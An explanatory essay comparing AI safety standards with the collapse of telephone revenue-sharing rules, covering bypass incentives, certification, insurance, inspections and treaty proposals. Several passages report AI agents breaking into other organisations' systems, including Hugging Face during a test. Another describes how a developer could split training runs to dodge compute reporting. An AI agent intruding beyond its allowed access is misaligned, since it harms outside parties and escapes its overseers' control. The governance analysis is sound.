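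None of these commitments on standards mentions the EU's AI Act. Mutual recognition usually changes who may test a product, but not the requirements it must meet. For example, a laboratory in Texas could certify a router for sale in France by testing it against the European requirements. The cooperation between standards bodies may support common standards, or produce transatlantic standards that compete with those of ISO and the IEC.

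The AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models a year after the joint statement, so the statement did not displace them. American pressure may still influence how strictly the EU applies the rules, but the clauses on standards provide no evidence of this.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. The two governments withdrew from a common text but did not bypass a standard, because the statement set out broad principles and contained no test or threshold to avoid.

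The United States and Britain also had different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris text. Vice President J. D. Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could cripple the AI industry, whereas the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain went on to coordinate the network of institutes, so its refusal was not a rejection of safety standards. It was more like the American declaration against the ITU's Recommendation D.50, which, like the Paris text, was not binding.

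### First steps or separate terms?

Two governments can often agree on a method sooner than forty can, and try it out before others adopt it. Telephone administrations did this with telex and automatic switching. China's foreign ministry takes a similar view of the dialogue with Washington, calling it an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI, according to Yeni Şafak. The ministry also wants the United Nations to have the central role in that governance.

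There is good reason to doubt that the United States intends the dialogue to lead there. Trump opposes global regulation, and the experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but that meeting need not produce a common text.

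The trade agreements better support the view that bilateral deals can settle terms without a common standard. Many of their clauses are nearly identical, so together they work somewhat like a multilateral agreement on American goods. But the United States negotiated with each partner separately, and the partners made no similar promises to one another. For example, a Malaysian manufacturer gains no right to sell in Indonesia on the terms that both countries give American companies.

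The British-American testing agreement is the most convincing first step toward common standards, because the partners planned from the beginning to work with other countries. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing would also become a first step if the two governments published their testing methods or let other countries use the incident channel. If they do neither, they could still reduce some of the danger between them, but other countries would continue to learn of incidents from the press.

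## Would AI safety standards fail as the telephone rules did, and what could prevent it?

The rules for sharing telephone revenue broke down once pairs of carriers could set their own terms and still reach everyone else's customers. Existing AI safety standards require too little to test whether such standards last, but five features of the telephone case help to judge whether a stricter one would.

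| Feature | Telephone revenue rules in the 1990s | Frontier AI safety | Is AI more exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of departing | Carriers stayed connected | An untested model still works for its customers | About the same |
| Visibility | Carriers could count minutes, though refile hid where calls came from | Most tests take place inside the company | More |
| Gain | Often tens of cents a minute | A lead over competitors, of unknown value | Probably more, in a close race |
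| Number of actors | Carriers in nearly 190 countries, plus resellers | A handful of leading developers | Less, for now |
| Speed of change | New services over several years | New models within months | More |

### Five points of comparison

A carrier that ignored the numbering plan would have lost its incoming calls, but a carrier could avoid the accounting rate and stay connected. A developer that skips a safety test doesn't lose any connections either. Brookings mentions two AI connection standards that companies are working on: the Model Context Protocol, which links models to outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which lets AI agents communicate. These should last for the same reason as the numbering plan, but their success would be poor evidence that safety tests will last. According to Mukherjee, Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU has pointed out that the rival mobile telephone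 standards GSM and CDMA eventually converged. But mobile operators gained from a larger common market, and developers have no similar reason to converge on strict limits.

Departures from a standard are harder to see in AI than in telephony. A telephone carrier that suddenly received fewer calls from one country at least knew that something had changed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that its developer keeps secret and uses only internally is harder to monitor than a released one. Such models can already do damage, as when OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face.

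In telephony, anyone could estimate the gain from bypass by comparing settlement rates with the cost of completing a call. An AI developer that skips a test gains time, but nobody knows what a month's lead is worth. Armstrong and colleagues showed in a 2016 model that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The gain from ignoring a requirement also depends on what it demands. A developer gives up relatively little by filtering dangerous questions, but it might lose the market if it stops work on its next model.

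AI safety standards are less exposed to this kind of failure because there are few leading developers, but that may change. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more companies could afford it. Telephony also began with few carriers in each country, and its rules weakened when new carriers entered.

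AI also changes faster than telephony did, and much faster than standards bodies work. Ho and colleagues noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A standard that names a dangerous level of capability could therefore be out of date on publication.

AI safety standards are more vulnerable than the telephone rules were on most of these features, but the features don't matter equally. With only six developers, each could let evaluators from the others into its laboratories to detect departures from the standards, which would be impossible with six hundred.

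### Who loses from a bypass?

Most of the telephone bypasses benefited callers. When an AI developer skips safety work, its customers may also benefit by getting a better model sooner, but the harm may fall on people who never used it. For example, an AI agent could disable the computers of a hospital that has no contract with the developer and may not know who the developer is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

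This also affects how much bypass is tolerable. If a quarter of calls left the accounting-rate system, those callers saved money and the network still worked. If seven of eight developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, a terrorist could still use the eighth developer's model. Forged internet packets pose the same problem.

Some AI standards could resemble the telephone rules more closely, by protecting established companies. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings calls the proposal "obviously self-serving", though it supports the idea with changes. If large developers wrote a standard that only they could afford to meet, a small company that got around it might benefit users.

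### The case that the pattern will recur

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uncertainty does not slow the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), because a catastrophe would strike every competitor, whoever caused it. Economists often expect uncertainty to slow a race, since a firm that may lose its investment has reason to wait.

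Suppose developer A believes that its rival will release an unsafe model whatever A does, and that the model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that ruins both companies. If A holds back, it still faces that risk and also loses the market. Because A sees the same risk of disaster either way, only the fear of coming second affects its decision.

This example assumes that A's release would add no danger. If A's model carried a separate 10% risk, releasing both would raise the total to 19%, and A would have some reason to wait, and more if waiting persuaded its rival to wait too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This is only partly reassuring, because they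 also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in an imaginary AI race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind tended more strongly towards the unsafe option. The game was simplified, so the experiment can't show how often real companies would skip a test, but it suggests that bypass of AI standards may begin with developers trying to catch up. Telephone bypass, by contrast, began on the busiest routes, between countries that wanted cheaper calls.

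Hidden testing makes this worse, because a developer that can't see whether its rival ran a test may assume the rival skipped it. And if the standard was written for last year's models, a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

Governments are under similar pressure. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but this is much harder across borders. Officials who fear falling behind a rival state might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

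### The case that AI will be different

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral sat at one table with the G7 leaders in Evian. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the governments not to "splinter" into different sets of rules. Companies that ask for common rules won't necessarily keep them, but this group is small enough to negotiate directly, whereas the world's telephone carriers and resellers were always too numerous to do so.

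Developers may also share a fear of accidents. One of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of how the public and regulators would react. Every developer would survive a moderate accident, but the one that caused it would probably lose the most customers. This partly answers the argument that a disaster that hurts all developers equally gives none of them a competitive reason to prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

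Liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. Liability may not yet have much effect in the United States. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that it may be difficult even to establish standing, the right to bring a case, for many potential AI harms. They want new laws that penalise irresponsible development and release.

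Customers could require AI companies to hold certificates, as large retailers require of their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same models and no single group of buyers has as much influence. A certificate can also mislead. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn that a company may display one without changing its practice, or follow a scheme that doesn't achieve its aims. They recommend that certifiers emphasise criteria that will stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria as AI changes. The lasting criteria are easier to certify, but they reveal little about whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

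The pessimists have the stronger argument when following a standard would make a developer lose its lead. If a requirement takes only a few days' work, the optimists are probably right, since even a modest fear of accidents or lost customers could be enough to keep developers complying.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a developer saves 10 by skipping a test but loses 40 in market access if caught, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected loss from skipping the test is 40*p*, so it is better off running the test if *p* exceeds 0.25.

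Detection has no effect unless a government acts on it. If inspectors catch 30% of skipped tests and governments always act, the expected loss is 12 and the developer runs the test. If governments act only half the time, the expected loss falls to 6 and the developer skips it.

A private deal also weakens the rule. Suppose one government promises to keep its market open to the developer whatever happens, and that market accounts for 20 of the 40. The developer then has a reason to run the test only if the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds 0.5. If the protected market is worth 30 or more, the developer has no reason to run the test even if detection is certain.

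In a close race, skipping the test might save 30, so *p* would have to exceed 0.75. False accusations also weaken the rule. If a developer that runs the test still has a 10% chance of losing market access by mistake, complying costs it 10 for the test plus an expected loss of 4, and *p* must exceed 0.35.

Most proposals for strengthening AI standards try to increase either the loss or the chance of detection.

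### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization to certify countries whose laws and regulators meet minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Similar threats to market access already support aviation standards. They suggest one possible set of standards, under which each country would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and models that take more than 10²⁴ calculations to train.

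In the stricter version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Governments normally have to act to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another do it. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to act to lift them.

Importers would bear much of the cost by paying more or going without some products, and chipmakers would lose sales. The plan needs an organisation that doesn't exist and minimum standards that nobody has agreed on. It also needs a way to trace AI through a supply chain. A carmaker might use a foreign model to write part of its software, and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the car. Trager and colleagues think that the restrictions could satisfy WTO law if they reduced the risks and no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

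China may object to the export restrictions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), prepared mostly by Chinese researchers and companies, criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" for reducing the room for cooperation.

Two large markets could defeat the system by agreeing to accept each other's AI products regardless of certification. Under the stricter version, the other members should then withdraw both countries' certificates, but doing so would lose them access to both markets, so they might prefer to do nothing. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could start a cascade. In a shorter article, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players. That would make agreement easier, but each departure would do more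 damage.

### Laws, government contracts and insurance

Lamanauskas said in an interview that enforcement mostly falls to national governments, with the ITU's help. Governments often cite a standard in a law, which saves them from writing the technical details themselves. In the EU, companies that follow standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Roberts and Ziosi report that these bodies are adopting some ISO/IEC standards directly but found others inadequate for the purpose.

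Taxpayers fund the regulators who enforce such laws, and domestic companies bear a further cost if their foreign competitors have weaker rules. No international text yet sets limits on dangerous capabilities, so a legislature would have none to cite. Brookings wants the G7 to make any common standards enforceable and to involve governments and civil society in writing them. But its examples mostly concern competition and access to computing power, so a G7 standard based on them might not cover weapons or runaway agents. Two governments could also weaken a national law by agreeing to accept each other's approvals, much as the parties to some American trade agreements already do for goods.

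A government could also refuse to buy any model that has not passed a specified test. Its own departments might then have to do without the most capable model. They would need a test precise enough to write into a contract, and auditors able to run it. A department and a supplier could get around the requirement by agreeing on a waiver, which would be most tempting when only one company offered what the department wanted.

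Insurance would put more of the cost on developers. The expert who mentioned Three Mile Island suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. Suppose six developers form a mutual and share losses equally. If one causes damage of 60, each pays 10, so the other five have good reason to inspect the careless one beforehand.

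The mutual would need records of past accidents to set its premiums. It would probably also need a law requiring developers to have insurance, since the most reckless developer would otherwise not join. Even then, a developer might find an outside insurer willing to cover it on easier terms. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the mutual, so its members would have little reason to insure against the worst outcomes.

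### An international body that checks

Ho and colleagues describe an international organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting by governments to inspections of large data centres. Closer inspection would be more likely to detect violations, but governments would find it harder to agree on.

Member states would pay for the inspectors, and states with leading developers would also risk their secrets. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues would leave national regulators to inspect the most advanced companies. Ho and colleagues add that some governments may not join because they fear others will cheat in secret. The organisation would need common tests, a way to protect confidential information and, above all, the consent of the states where the leading developers are. Negotiations on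 verification are often difficult, as they were for chemical weapons, and those on biological weapons failed.

Governments might also end up with more than one such body. Hassabis wants the United States to lead, China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference report calls for a system centred on the United Nations. If each attracted its own members, AI safety could split into rival standards, as colour television did.

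The United States and China could agree to inspect each other's AI developers and keep the results private, instead of relying on a common inspectorate. This might reduce the danger, but other countries would have to trust the two governments, which could also agree to overlook each other's violations.

### What inspectors and machines could see

Training a very large model is hard to hide completely because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to look for hidden training. Inspectors could search for undeclared data centres and check building plans for hidden rooms. Cameras could show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips, and suppliers' records could reveal undeclared equipment.

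*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing (for example, by satellite), inspections and, last, devices built into the chips. The devices need more research, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

These methods are better at finding a training run than at showing whether the developer then tested the model honestly. Some give information too coarse to check a ban on a particular kind of development. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection may be more useful for that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the possibility that AI systems could one day review a company's code for compliance without leaking its secrets.

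Chipmakers, cloud companies and data centre operators would bear much of the cost of keeping records and installing equipment, and would pass some of it on to their customers. A developer could try to avoid detection by dividing its work. Suppose cloud companies must report any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. A developer that needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ could buy half from each of two cloud companies, and neither would have anything to report. As with refile, each company would see only part of the activity. Trager and colleagues recognise this danger and would require data centres to report customers who are training frontier models, but a cloud company colluding with the developer could leave that customer out of its reports. Records of who bought the chips might still expose the evasion.

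### A treaty that could stop development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would audit the model during development, with access to its inner workings, and private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty is conditional because member states would have to make sure a developer paused only if the institutes found that its model posed an unacceptable risk.

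The state that had to stop one of its own leading companies would bear most of the burden. The treaty would also need an agreed threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals would revise the threshold once a year, and others every couple of months.

The lack of a reliable test is a more serious problem. Britain's AI institute acknowledged in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a model as safe. An institute could order a pause if it found a dangerous capability, but if it found none, it still couldn't be confident that the model was harmless. Scholefield and colleagues concede that governments and the public may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they recommend requiring companies to report incidents.

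They consider the treaty ineffective without both the United States and China. Those two governments could also make it ineffective by accepting each other's assurances instead of audits, and no other member could realistically make either stop. But if the two agreed to pause any model that failed a common test, their agreement would cover most of the leading developers without waiting for anyone else to sign.
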